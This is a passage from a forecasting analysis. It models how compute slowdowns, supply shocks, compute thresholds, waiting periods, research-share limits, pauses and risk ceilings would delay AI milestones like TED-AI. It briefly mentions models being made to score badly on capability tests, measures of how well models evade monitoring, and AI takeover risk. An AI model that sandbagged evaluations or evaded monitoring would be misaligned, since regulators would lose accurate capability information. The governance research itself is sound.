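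Progress since then has been fast enough to change this result. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the longest horizon among public models at 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Reaching that from 27 hours takes log₂(167 ÷ 27) ≈ 2.6 doublings, or about 9.5 months, so a one-month horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in early September 2027. The slowdown in OpenAI's projections begins after that date, so it would not delay the one-month horizon.

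The slowdown would still delay a later milestone. A one-year horizon, about 2,000 hours, is 6.2 doublings or 22 months away, in the autumn of 2028. If compute growth halved at the start of 2028, the last nine months of progress would take 18 months, and the milestone would slip to mid-2029.

A slowdown that began immediately would affect both milestones. If compute growth halved today and horizon growth halved with it, the horizon would double every 7.2 months, and the one-month milestone would arrive in 19 months, in June 2028, instead of in 9.5 months.

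### Why the delay is probably shorter

The 19-month figure assumes that compute alone drives research and that software progress slows as soon as compute does. Relaxing either assumption shortens the delay:

| If compute growth halves today and... | Time to a 167-hour horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| horizon growth halves at once | 19 months | 9.5 months |
| the human research staff keeps growing | 17 months | 8 months |
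| software progress slows gradually | 15 months | 5.5 months |
| the recent speed-up doesn't depend on compute | 13 months | 3 months |

The second row uses a check in the paper's appendix, which assumes that researchers as well as experiments produce better software. Under that assumption, and with OpenAI's staff having grown about 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

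The gradual slowdown in the third row follows from the second equation. When experiment compute starts growing more slowly, the company keeps the compute it already has, and ideas are no harder to find than before. If doubling experiment compute doubles the rate of discovery (λ = 1) and compute had been quadrupling every year, software progress is only halfway to its new, slower rate seven months after the change. Whitfill and colleagues leave out this transition because it lasts only months, which is reasonable for a forecast to 2033 but not for a milestone expected within a year.

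The transition matters even more if compute stops growing. The proportional formula then gives zero horizon growth, so the milestone never arrives. With gradual adjustment and the same assumptions, it arrives in about six years.

The last row covers the paper's most important exclusion, which is AI that speeds up AI research without extra compute. Whitfill and colleagues say that the model fails if such a software-only acceleration begins, and recent data suggest that something like it has. The horizon's doubling time has fallen from 7 months to 3.6, so its growth rate has nearly doubled. For compute alone to explain that, compute growth would have to have risen from fourfold a year to about fifteenfold.

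METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers a different explanation. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the increase is probably due to AI doing research, and METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent a further increase. Outsiders can't check this very well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

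Suppose compute growth still supports the old seven-month doubling time, and AI labor and other changes supply the rest of the growth. Halving compute growth reduces only the first part, so the doubling time lengthens from 3.6 months to about 4.8, and the milestone is 13 months away. This probably underestimates the delay, because a company with less compute than planned can run fewer AI researchers, and its weaker models will be worse at research.

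Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI labor has roughly doubled the pace of progress without hitting a compute bottleneck. He thinks this refutes economists who expected a severe bottleneck from the start, but he always found a later bottleneck more plausible, and that remains possible. As AI labor grows relative to experiment compute, researchers are more likely to be waiting for experiments to finish.

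Some software improvements also depend on large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that raises efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run but by a factor of 4 in one 100,000 times larger. If training runs stop growing, researchers never get the full benefit of such methods. He expects the effect to be small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and the scale of training changes little in that time.

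Errors in the time horizon also affect the delay. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times change by less than 10% under different treatments of the human data, but that the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would move the one-month milestone about four months earlier or later. Since halving compute growth doubles the remaining wait in the simple version of the model, the delay could be from 5 to 14 months.

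The error may be much larger for real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons at 80% reliability with data on how staff use AI inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark figures are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. If the 27-hour figure were 33 times too high, the one-month milestone would be about 28 months away at METR's doubling time, and halving compute growth would delay it by another 28 months. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing more slowly than the benchmarks imply, which would lengthen both 28-month figures. His comparison relies partly on converting one benchmark score into another. He also lacks most of Anthropic's data, and he discusses the objection that Anthropic is far ahead.

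For a milestone about nine months away, 3 to 8 months seems a more defensible estimate of the delay from halving compute growth than the full 9.5 months. If AI is much less capable at work than on benchmarks, the milestone is further away, and the same loss of compute delays it more.

### What cheaper training means for compute thresholds

Many AI rules apply only when a training run uses more than a set number of operations, called a compute threshold. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and President Biden's 2023 order used the same number for its reporting requirement. A compute threshold is easy to state and lets regulators ignore small developers. It works as long as the most capable models are also the ones that took the most compute to train.

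*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A rule that applied only to individual models above 10²⁶ would miss most of these models. SB 53 partly avoids the problem because its duties apply to developers, and a company that has trained even one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer.

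A fixed threshold also weakens as algorithms improve. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would delay a capability that takes 10²⁷ operations today by about 22 months. Their 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 37 times a year, which gives a delay of anywhere from 8 months to three and a half years. To hold capability constant, a regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold without knowing by how much.

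The opening post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure as very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. The forecaster Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" Claude models need not include the strongest ones. He guesses that Anthropic's next large training run, which the company has postponed to January, could use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. If so, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would still prevent the run, though the company might get some of the same capability from better methods.

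Although algorithms dominate, compute is still important because experiments need it too. Kaplan considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. In one version of their model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes only a tenth of a company's research compute. A company that trains a model with 10²⁶ operations would then use about 9 × 10²⁶ more on experiments, which a cap on single training runs would not limit.

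A cap on training runs and a limit on total compute can therefore have very different effects. By the paper's estimates, training compute accounts for about half of horizon growth. Freezing it while experiments continue to expand would move the one-month milestone from 9.5 months away to about 19 months away. If algorithms account for 80% of the growth, which would fit Kaplan's description better, the same freeze would move the milestone to only about 12 months away. But if experiments drive algorithmic progress, halving the growth of all compute would eventually halve progress in both cases. Kaplan's evidence therefore weakens the case for caps on training runs much more than the case for limits on total compute.

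One alternative is to limit what training achieves instead of how much compute it uses. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. Better methods and more compute both lower the loss, so this limit would not weaken as algorithms improved, unlike a compute threshold.

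Loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could push companies toward more reinforcement learning. He would combine tests of finished models with measures of how well they evade monitoring and how much of the development work AI does.

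In a timeline model, a limit on loss would hold pretraining's effective compute constant but still allow improvements from reinforcement learning. A forecaster who treated the limit as a complete halt to progress would overstate the delay.

### Shortages, slumps and data center moratoria

A supply shock usually interrupts growth for a time instead of halving it permanently. Suppose a company ends up with less compute than it planned, after which growth returns to its old rate. The long-run delay is then the time needed to make up the shortfall:

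delay in months = 12 × ln(planned compute ÷ actual compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

In this example, a company planned to quadruple its compute in a year, from 1 unit to 4, which is close to the recent growth rate of training compute. The shocks below are illustrative in size, last for that year, and affect only the 3 units the company planned to add.

| Shock | Compute after a year | Shortfall | Delay |
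|---|---|---|---|
| Costlier memory chips make each server 25% more expensive, on a fixed budget | 3.4 units | 15% | 1.4 months |
| Chip factories deliver 30% less than planned | 3.1 units | 22.5% | 2.2 months |
| A third of the new capacity has no electricity | 3 units | 25% | 2.5 months |
| Investors fund half the planned purchases | 2.5 units | 37.5% | 4.1 months |
| A moratorium blocks half the new data center capacity | 2.5 units | 37.5% | 4.1 months |
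| A moratorium blocks all new data center capacity | 1 unit | 75% | 12 months |

The investment slump and the partial moratorium cause the same delay because they leave the company with the same compute. These figures assume that software progress has had time to adjust, so a milestone due during the year would slip by less. They also depend on how fast compute is growing. If it were only doubling each year, a 25% shortfall would take five months to make up instead of two and a half.

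The delays can't be added together, because new compute needs chips, memory, buildings and electricity, and whichever is scarcest sets the limit. Suppose chip factories deliver 30% less than planned in the same year that a moratorium blocks half the new capacity. The company has chips for 3.1 units but room for only 2.5, so the total delay is 4.1 months, not the 6.3 months you would get by adding the two delays. The moratorium adds about two months to the delay the shortage would have caused alone. If the chip shortage were worse than the moratorium, the moratorium would add no delay. A forecaster should therefore estimate a law's delay against the supply of compute that companies would actually have had, which may be well below their announced plans.

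A no-slowdown forecast should include supply shocks, because they aren't deliberate attempts to slow AI. If the forecast already accounts for expensive memory or slow grid connections, only a shortage worse than expected justifies adding more delay.

A data center moratorium belongs on the same rung of the scenario ladder as limits on training or internal AI research, because it reduces the same inputs. Its effect on frontier compute depends heavily on its terms. A ban on new permits leaves existing data centers running and usually lets builders finish sites that already have permits. If those sites supply all the growth that companies planned for the next year, the ban can't delay a milestone due in September 2027. A ban on connecting finished sites to the grid would affect compute much sooner.

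Companies can also respond to a state moratorium by building elsewhere. If the state would have hosted 10% of a company's new capacity, and four-fifths of that moves to other states without delay, the company loses 2% of its planned additions, which delays it by about four days. A federal moratorium would prevent companies from moving capacity to other states, although they could still build abroad.

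A compute shortfall may also affect the leading AI companies less than the industry as a whole. The companies with the most money can outbid the rest for scarce chips, and a company can move chips from serving customers to research, so an industry-wide shortfall of 25% could leave the leader's research almost unaffected. To forecast a milestone that only one company has to reach, the forecaster needs that company's research compute, and national figures for chips or data centers are a poor substitute.

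## Calculating the delay from limits on research inside AI companies

Legal limits on how much compute an AI company uses for research, or on which AI models may help with that research, can slow its progress even if it has all the chips it planned for. No government has tried such limits yet, so every estimate of the delay comes from a timeline model. These estimates range from a few days to more than a year.

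### Four options for pacing a company

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues proposed four rules that the US government could impose on the leading AI companies. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on running existing models for customers (external inference). They treat a pause as a stopgap, partly because companies could stockpile training data and engineers could still find cheaper ways to run the models.

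A looser rule would set minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for external inference and 25% for safety research that the company publishes. That leaves 5% for making models more capable. Alternatively, a rule could let companies do AI research only with older models, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months ago.

The most ambitious option is a ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by outside assessors with the same access as employees. Lifland and colleagues think this would be the best regime if competent people ran it. But it would take the longest to prepare. It would also depend most on the assessors' judgment, so a hostile government could more easily use it against a company it disliked.

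### Amodei's waiting period

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a milder version of the nine-month rule. A company couldn't use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones for the first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could later make the wait much longer. Amodei called the idea "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". It is one of five principles he wants in legislation, along with mandatory testing and evaluators embedded in the companies. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum standard. A state might then be free to require a longer wait.

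Anthropic's 14-day wait is a shorter version of the same rule. Anthropic will also postpone pretraining for at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

In an earlier essay, Amodei hoped pacing might give "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the wait in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are short because the company continues its research during the wait, using its best model that has already completed the wait, which is only slightly weaker than the new one.

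*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives similar figures for earlier milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) by about 2 months and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about 2 and 4 weeks, respectively. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining causes a median delay of only 2 or 3 days, because researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime. Lifland thinks this last figure is slightly too low.

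These results agree partly because they come from the same model. They are also based on a stricter rule than Amodei proposed. Lifland assumes that the 60-to-90-day wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model, and calls this assumption generous.

### Why a 60-day wait costs more than 60 days

The wait applies to every new model, so its effect compounds. A simple example shows how. Suppose the pace of research is proportional to the ability of the AI doing it, and that this ability would grow at a rate r if the company could use each new model at once. With a wait of W, the company always works with a model that is W behind the newest. If ability now grows at a slower rate g, that older model is weaker by a factor of e^(−gW), so

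g = r × e^(−gW)

Suppose also that ability would double every 3.6 months without a wait, and that takeoff would last a year:

| Wait | Doubling time | Delay to the end of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3.9 months | 1 month |
| 60 days | 4.8 months | 4 months |
| 90 days | 5.3 months | 5.7 months |
| 9 months | 7.9 months | 14 months |

The first two delays are close to Gould and Bostock's, though partly by luck, since the year-long takeoff was an arbitrary choice. The wait would have to be about seven months to delay the end of takeoff by a full year.

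The same equation supports Amodei's comparison of the rule to a control rod, because the rule slows AI most when AI is improving fastest. If ability would otherwise double every week, a 60-day wait would stretch the doubling time to about four weeks. Lifland and colleagues list this as an advantage of the nine-month version, since people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should expect to lose little under the rule.

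Gould and Bostock are right that a 60-day wait would not delay AI by a year or two, but Amodei offered 60 days as a starting point and did not claim that the wait alone would achieve everything he hoped for from pacing. How much the policy delays AI therefore depends mostly on whether the agency lengthens the wait, so a forecaster should treat a fixed 60-day wait and one that grows to nine months as separate scenarios.

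### When the clock starts

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how a legislature might write such a rule. The developer would save versions of a model, called checkpoints, throughout its training. For each one it would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights. It could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait was over. The wait could begin at 10 days and rise to as many as 90.

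If the developer files a checkpoint every week, the best model it can use is always between X and X + 7 days old, which is close to what Lifland modeled. If a single waiting period started with the first checkpoint and covered every later one that was similar enough, much of the wait would pass while training continued, so the same 60 days would cause a shorter delay.

The delay also depends on how a new model is defined. Amodei's wait covers models with "significantly greater capabilities". If that means greater than the previous version's, a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. annawang prevents this by comparing each checkpoint with the last model to complete its wait, so small steps eventually add up to a covered model. A developer that wrongly classified a model as exempt would pay a penalty.

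Patel (2026) proposes in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that a model be available to the public for at least 90 days before it helps build its successor. Requiring approval before public release hardly affects a SAR date on its own, but under Patel's rule it would also limit research. If approval took 60 days, researchers would have to wait 150 days before using the model to build its successor, and if the regulator refused approval, they could never use it for that purpose.

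### Cutting the research share

Minimum shares for customers and safety work by reducing the compute left for capability research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models this for the takeoff period of a single company:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

F is capability, which runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI. K is the company's compute, and x is the share it spends on capability research. The exponent ε measures how strongly the pace responds to research compute, and φ(F) measures how much faster research goes as the models doing it improve.

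Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that compute doubles every six months and that ε is 1/2, so research with a quarter of the compute goes half as fast. At full speed the company spends half its compute on capability research, and takeoff lasts 18 months.

To find how long takeoff lasts at a lower share, divide both sides by φ(F) and add up over the whole takeoff. The left side then depends only on the distance from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, which is the same at any speed. The right side is the total research effort. Because compute doubles every six months and ε is 1/2, effort at a constant share doubles every twelve. Setting the slowed company's total equal to the full-speed company's gives a formula that Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, derives in a more general form:

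2^(T/12) − 1 = √(x₀/x) × (2^(T₀/12) − 1)

At full speed, the research share x₀ is 50% and the length T₀ is 18 months, which makes the last bracket about 1.83. If the share falls to 5%, the square root is about 3.16 and the right side is about 5.78. Then 2^(T/12) is about 6.78, and T is about 33 months.

With a tenth of the compute, takeoff lasts 33 months instead of 18, so the cut delays TED-AI by 15 months. Takeoff would last ten times as long, or 180 months, if compute stayed constant and the pace were proportional to it. Diminishing returns alone reduce the 180 months to 57, compute growth alone reduces it to 37, and the two together reduce it to 33.

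Halving the share to 25% delays TED-AI by only four months. A company that starts the same path τ months late has more compute by then, so it can follow the path exactly with a smaller share:

x = x₀ × 2^(−τ/6)

After a year, the company has four times the compute, and 12.5% of it does the work that 50% did before. After 20 months it has ten times as much, and 5% does the same work. A company that works at 5% from the start must finish at least as early as one that does nothing for 20 months and then works at 5%. So cutting the share to 5% can't delay TED-AI by more than 20 months, whatever the values of ε and φ. The formula in the previous section for making up a compute shortfall gives the same 20 months for a 90% shortfall.

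The delay depends more on the growth of compute than on the length of takeoff:

| Full-speed takeoff | Compute doubles every | Takeoff with a 5% share | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 6 months | 20 months | 11 months |
| 18 months | 6 months | 33 months | 15 months |
| 36 months | 6 months | 54 months | 18 months |
| 18 months | 12 months | 40 months | 22 months |

The 18-month figure comes from an example Lifland and colleagues gave in August. Their later forecasts suggest a shorter takeoff, so the first row may now be more realistic than the second.

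The rule might also change how fast compute grows, though Gan assumes it would not. A company that had to use 70% of its compute to serve customers might earn more and buy more chips, which would shorten the delay. But investors might lose interest in a company that could barely improve its models, which would lengthen the delay.

### Pauses, and where the extra time falls

In Gan's model, a pause delays TED-AI by less than its own length unless the rules also limit research afterwards. If a company stops capability research for the first 12 months of takeoff and then goes back to spending half its compute on it, it reaches TED-AI in month 23, 5 months late. It restarts with four times the compute. If the pause begins in month 10 instead, TED-AI is 8.5 months late, because the company has less of the takeoff left to catch up. To keep the full 12-month delay, the government would have to limit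 capability research to 12.5% of the company's compute after the pause.

The milestones just after the pause are still a full year late. A forecaster therefore can't apply the same delay to both a SAR and TED-AI.

Rules also differ in which part of takeoff they lengthen. Lifland and colleagues argue that extra time is most useful near the end, when the danger is greatest and AI is good enough to help with safety. They concede that fixed shares of compute mostly add time too early. Gan's equations bear this out:

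| Rule | Months in the first half of the capability range | Months in the second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 15.1 | 2.9 | 18 |
| Research share cut to 5% | 29.2 | 4.0 | 33.1 |
| Research only with models at least 9 months old | 19.6 | 6.0 | 25.6 |

Cutting the research share to 5% adds about 14 months to the first half and only one to the second. The nine-month rule delays TED-AI by half as much overall but adds three months to the second half. It therefore gives people more additional time with the most capable models, which a comparison of TED-AI dates alone would not show.

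The nine-month rule causes a delay of about 7.5 months in Gan's model, compared with 14 months in the earlier simple example, where AI was the only source of progress. Gan's model also includes progress from growing compute, and it limits AI's contribution to a tenfold speed-up by the end of takeoff. A 60-day wait in Gan's model delays TED-AI by about 2.6 months, a little below Lifland's range.

### Risk ceilings have no fixed delay

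A forecaster can calculate the date of TED-AI under fixed compute shares without knowing anything about safety research, but under a ceiling on risk, the date depends on how quickly safety research can reduce the risk to the permitted level.

Without safety research, the final model in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the company would have to halve the danger 5.8 times to comply. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all the company's compute goes to safety, so complying takes at least 17 months, which is less than the 18 months that takeoff lasts anyway. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum rises to 34 months, which delays TED-AI by at least 16 months. If it is a quarter as productive, the delay is more than four years. The true delays would be longer, since the company also needs compute to develop the model.

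Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms. Gan infers it from a guess by Lifland and colleagues that a well-run risk ceiling would cut the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. A timeline model therefore needs a wide range of delays for a risk ceiling. The range should include zero, because assessors under pressure from the companies might estimate risks too low for the ceiling to slow anything.

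### Research that is hard to check

Gan treats research as a single activity that speeds up as AI improves. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model to separate two research skills. One is choosing small experiments whose results carry over to full-scale training, which AI can practice because it gets clear feedback. The other is knowing whether a better score reflects a better model or one that has only learned to do well on the test, which is much harder to check and so harder to train.

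In the base version, AI improves at the first task by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, but at the second by only 0.5, and TED-AI arrives in February 2029. If AI improves at both tasks at the same rate of 3 standard deviations, TED-AI arrives in June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's own median.

Neither version includes any pacing, so the 20-month gap between them reflects a disagreement about AI, not an effect of policy. But the gap changes which laws could take effect before TED-AI. A law that took effect in July 2028 would come a year after TED-AI in the faster version and seven months before it in the slower one.

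ronbodkin's model also tracks how researchers divide their time between writing code, judging experiments and overseeing AI agents, and it considers what would happen if people had to understand and answer for the work. Such a requirement would slow research more as AI got faster. Suppose a research project takes 20 days and a new rule adds 2 days of human review. The rule makes the project 10% longer. Once AI can do the same project in 2 days, the review doubles its length.

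The review might also speed up some research. If hard-to-check tasks are holding AI back, careful reviewers might stop a company from spending months on a method that only improves test scores. That would offset some of the delay, but probably not much, since companies already have good reason to do such checks themselves.

### Evasion and misclassified compute

A strict limit on the research share loses much of its effect if a company evades it even slightly. In Gan's model, cutting the share to 5% delays TED-AI by 15 months, but the delay falls to 10 months if the company secretly uses another 5% of its compute for capability research. Under a 25% limit, the same evasion would shorten the delay by only about one month, because 5 extra percentage points would increase research compute by a fifth rather than double it.

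Lifland and colleagues expect some leakage even from companies that follow the rules. In their own modeling of the 70% and 25% minimums, they assume the safety research advances capabilities as much as using another 5% of compute for capability research would.

Most of the proposal's delay comes from the minimum for safety. If customers get 70% of the compute and safety keeps its usual 5%, capability research still has 25%, and TED-AI is delayed by four months. Raising safety to 25% brings the delay to 15 months. This reliance on the safety minimum is a weakness in the proposal, because the line between safety and capability research is the hardest one for a regulator to draw. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that cloud providers can see whether a job is training or inference, but that the purpose of research is much less obvious. A 90% minimum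 for external inference would avoid the need to draw that line and still delay TED-AI by about 10 months, though it would leave very little compute for safety.

To deal with misclassified research, Lifland and colleagues would require companies to publish the results of their safety work and nearly all the code. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would then pay for all of it but share the benefits with its rivals. They suggest starting with a minimum of about 5%, low enough that little harm would be done if all of it leaked, and raising it as regulators learned what worked. However, companies may avoid using their best methods in safety experiments if they have to reveal them.

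External inference can also be misused. An outside firm could buy access to a model, use it to generate training data and sell the data back to the AI company. To prevent this, AI companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Lifland and colleagues think protected whistleblowers might be enough to enforce such a rule if the penalties were harsh, but they would prefer auditors working inside the companies.

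To enforce limits on which models may do research, an auditor has to decide what counts as research. An engineer who asks a new model to fix a bug may be helping to build its successor. Exemptions for safety testing are hard to avoid, since the purpose of the wait is to allow it, but companies could use each exemption to get around the rule. If regulators also adjust the limits according to capability tests, a company has a reason to make its models score badly. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably detect this by briefly training a model on research tasks and seeing whether its scores jumped.

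Evasion, like weak enforcement, needs separate scenarios. If a 5% limit is equally likely to hold or to be evaded, with a true share of 20% under evasion, the delay is equally likely to be 15 months or 5.5 months.

### If companies would have waited anyway

A law adds less delay if companies are already holding back. Suppose Anthropic leads and keeps its 14-day wait throughout takeoff. By Gould and Bostock's figures, that wait alone causes 37 days of delay and a 60-day law causes 126, so the law would add 89 days. If Anthropic would have dropped the wait once a rival got close, the law would add the full 126. Lifland describes the 14-day commitment as an experiment, so it may not last.

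One company's wait can also delay the milestone by less than the length of the wait, because the milestone arrives when any company reaches it. If OpenAI is 20 days behind Anthropic and doesn't wait, Anthropic's 37-day wait delays superintelligence by only 20 days. A law that bound both companies would then add 106 days.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* examines why companies might not wait for long. In this version of Gan's model, three companies compete for a commercial prize that favors whoever arrives first, while an accident at any of them would destroy what they all stand to gain. When they race, they finish takeoff in 18 months. If they agreed on the single research share that was best for all three, takeoff would last 69 months. If only one company adopts that share, the others slow down only partway.

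The 69 months is not a realistic estimate of what a law would do. By the formula for arrival dates, it requires a research share of about 0.06%, which would nearly stop capability research. It also depends on a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Still, the result suggests that companies will tend to wait less voluntarily than they would collectively prefer, which leaves more delay for a law to add.

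Companies could also respond to a law in ways that shorten the delay. A waiting period doesn't limit the share of compute that a company spends on research, so the company could raise that share to make up for using older models. According to Gan, each extra percentage point brings TED-AI forward by 0.11 months when the share is near 50%. Ten extra points would shorten the delay by about a month, which is more than a third of the delay that a 60-day wait causes in the same model.

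### Inputs and results

Some of the delays in this literature are assumptions. Gan sets the risk ceiling so that it delays development by exactly 12 months, because Lifland and colleagues think China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. For the same reason, Gan's version of the rule about older models uses a lag of 21 months instead of nine. Neither delay is evidence that these policies would slow AI by a year.

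The calculated 33-month takeoff depends on several judgments. The 18-month takeoff at full speed is an example from the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the 50% research share, the six-month doubling time for compute and the value of ε. The 75% chance of catastrophe, probably the most disputed number in the papers, does not affect the 33-month figure.

At least one of these inputs, the research share, can be compared with data. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan reports that, according to one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If all of that went to capability research, cutting the share to 5% would stretch takeoff to 36 months instead of 33. The error in the research share therefore matters less than the uncertainty about how fast compute will grow.

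The AI Futures Project's figures for waiting periods also depend on judgments, including about how much AI speeds up research. Lifland stresses that they are medians of wide distributions. In the table, "calculated" marks figures that follow from Gan's equations but that Gan doesn't report.

| Rule | Model | Assumed baseline | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of pretraining | AI Futures Project (Lifland) | Other research continues | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
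| 14-day wait | AI Futures Project (Lifland) | Wait applies throughout takeoff | 2 weeks to SAR, 4 weeks to TED-AI |
| 14-day wait | AI Futures Project (Gould and Bostock) | No wait | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | AI Futures Project (Gould and Bostock) | No wait | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 60-to-90-day wait | AI Futures Project (Lifland) | Starts January 2027, covers every improvement | 2 months to SAR, 3.5–5 months to TED-AI |
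| 60-day wait | Gan, calculated | 18-month takeoff | 2.6 months to TED-AI |
| Only models at least 9 months old | Gan, calculated | 18-month takeoff | 7.5 months to TED-AI |
| 12-month pause at the start, then full speed | Gan, calculated | 18-month takeoff | 5 months to TED-AI |
| 12-month pause at the start, then a 12.5% research share | Gan | 18-month takeoff | 12 months to every milestone |
| Research share cut to 25% | Gan | 18-month takeoff, 50% share | 4 months to TED-AI |
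| Research share cut to 5%, with another 5% leaking | Gan, calculated | 18-month takeoff, 50% share | 10 months to TED-AI |
| Research share cut to 5% | Gan, calculated | 18-month takeoff, 50% share | 15 months to TED-AI |
| Risk ceiling, if safety research is half as productive as assumed | Gan, calculated | 18-month takeoff | At least 16 months to TED-AI |

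## Whether foreign developers cancel out a US slowdown

US law binds companies in the United States, but a milestone arrives when any developer in the world reaches it. A rule that delays American companies by two years will delay Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) by less than that if a Chinese company gets there first. The forecaster needs the earlier of two dates:

first arrival = min(US date, foreign date)

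The date when any developer first reaches TED-AI is different from the length of the US lead, though people often confuse the two. Suppose that, without new rules, a US company would reach TED-AI in January 2028 and a Chinese company in October 2028. A US rule that slows the US company by six months shrinks its lead from nine months to three, but delays the first arrival by the full six months. A rule that slows the US company by 24 months puts the Chinese company first, so foreign competition limits the delay in the first arrival to nine months.

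The example also assumes that a US slowdown doesn't change China's date. If Chinese developers get much of their progress from American ones, the slowdown will delay China too.

### A leader and a follower

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a second country to the takeoff model from the previous section. The leader advances as before. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from, copying or stealing the leader's work:

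follower's speed = a + δG

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the capability gap between the leader and the follower, and δ is the fraction of that gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion is fast while the leader is far ahead and stops when the follower catches up, because there is nothing left to copy.

If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG₀ ÷ a

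T* is the catch-up time in months, ln is the natural logarithm, and G₀ is the gap when the leader halts. The ratio u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at that moment. If u is 4, diffusion contributes 80% of the total.

Catching up takes longer than the size of the lead suggests, because a follower slows down as it has less left to copy. A follower that had been keeping pace six months behind would close the gap in six months if it held its speed. With a u of 3.9, it instead closes about 69% of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

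That formula assumes the follower's own research moves at a constant speed. In Gan's full model, both countries' compute doubles every six months and better AI speeds up their research. The follower starts six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion, and catches a halted leader in 12 months. The simple formula gives about 16 months with the same values of u and δ.

The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan chose a and δ to fit two guesses by Lifland and colleagues, a US lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about a year, and the 81% follows from those guesses. Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from diffusion. In the simple formula, a 12-month catch-up time implies 94% if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight.

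### What happens during a long US pause

If the US stops capability research at the Automated Coder for 36 months while the follower continues at full speed, the follower passes the frozen US frontier in month 12. The US restarts in month 36, retakes the lead about two months later and reaches TED-AI in month 39.6, still ahead of the follower. Without the pause, the US would have reached TED-AI in month 18, so the pause delays the first arrival by 21.6 months, even though the US spends more than two years behind.

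The US recovers because its compute keeps growing during the pause. After 36 months, the US has 64 times as much compute, which makes its research eight times as fast at any given capability and shortens the takeoff from 18 months to 3.6. The follower has nobody to copy once it is ahead, and its own research runs at 13% of the US pace at the same capability and date. By Gan's equations, the follower would reach TED-AI on its own around month 48. The US would have to pause for almost 46 months for the follower to get there first.

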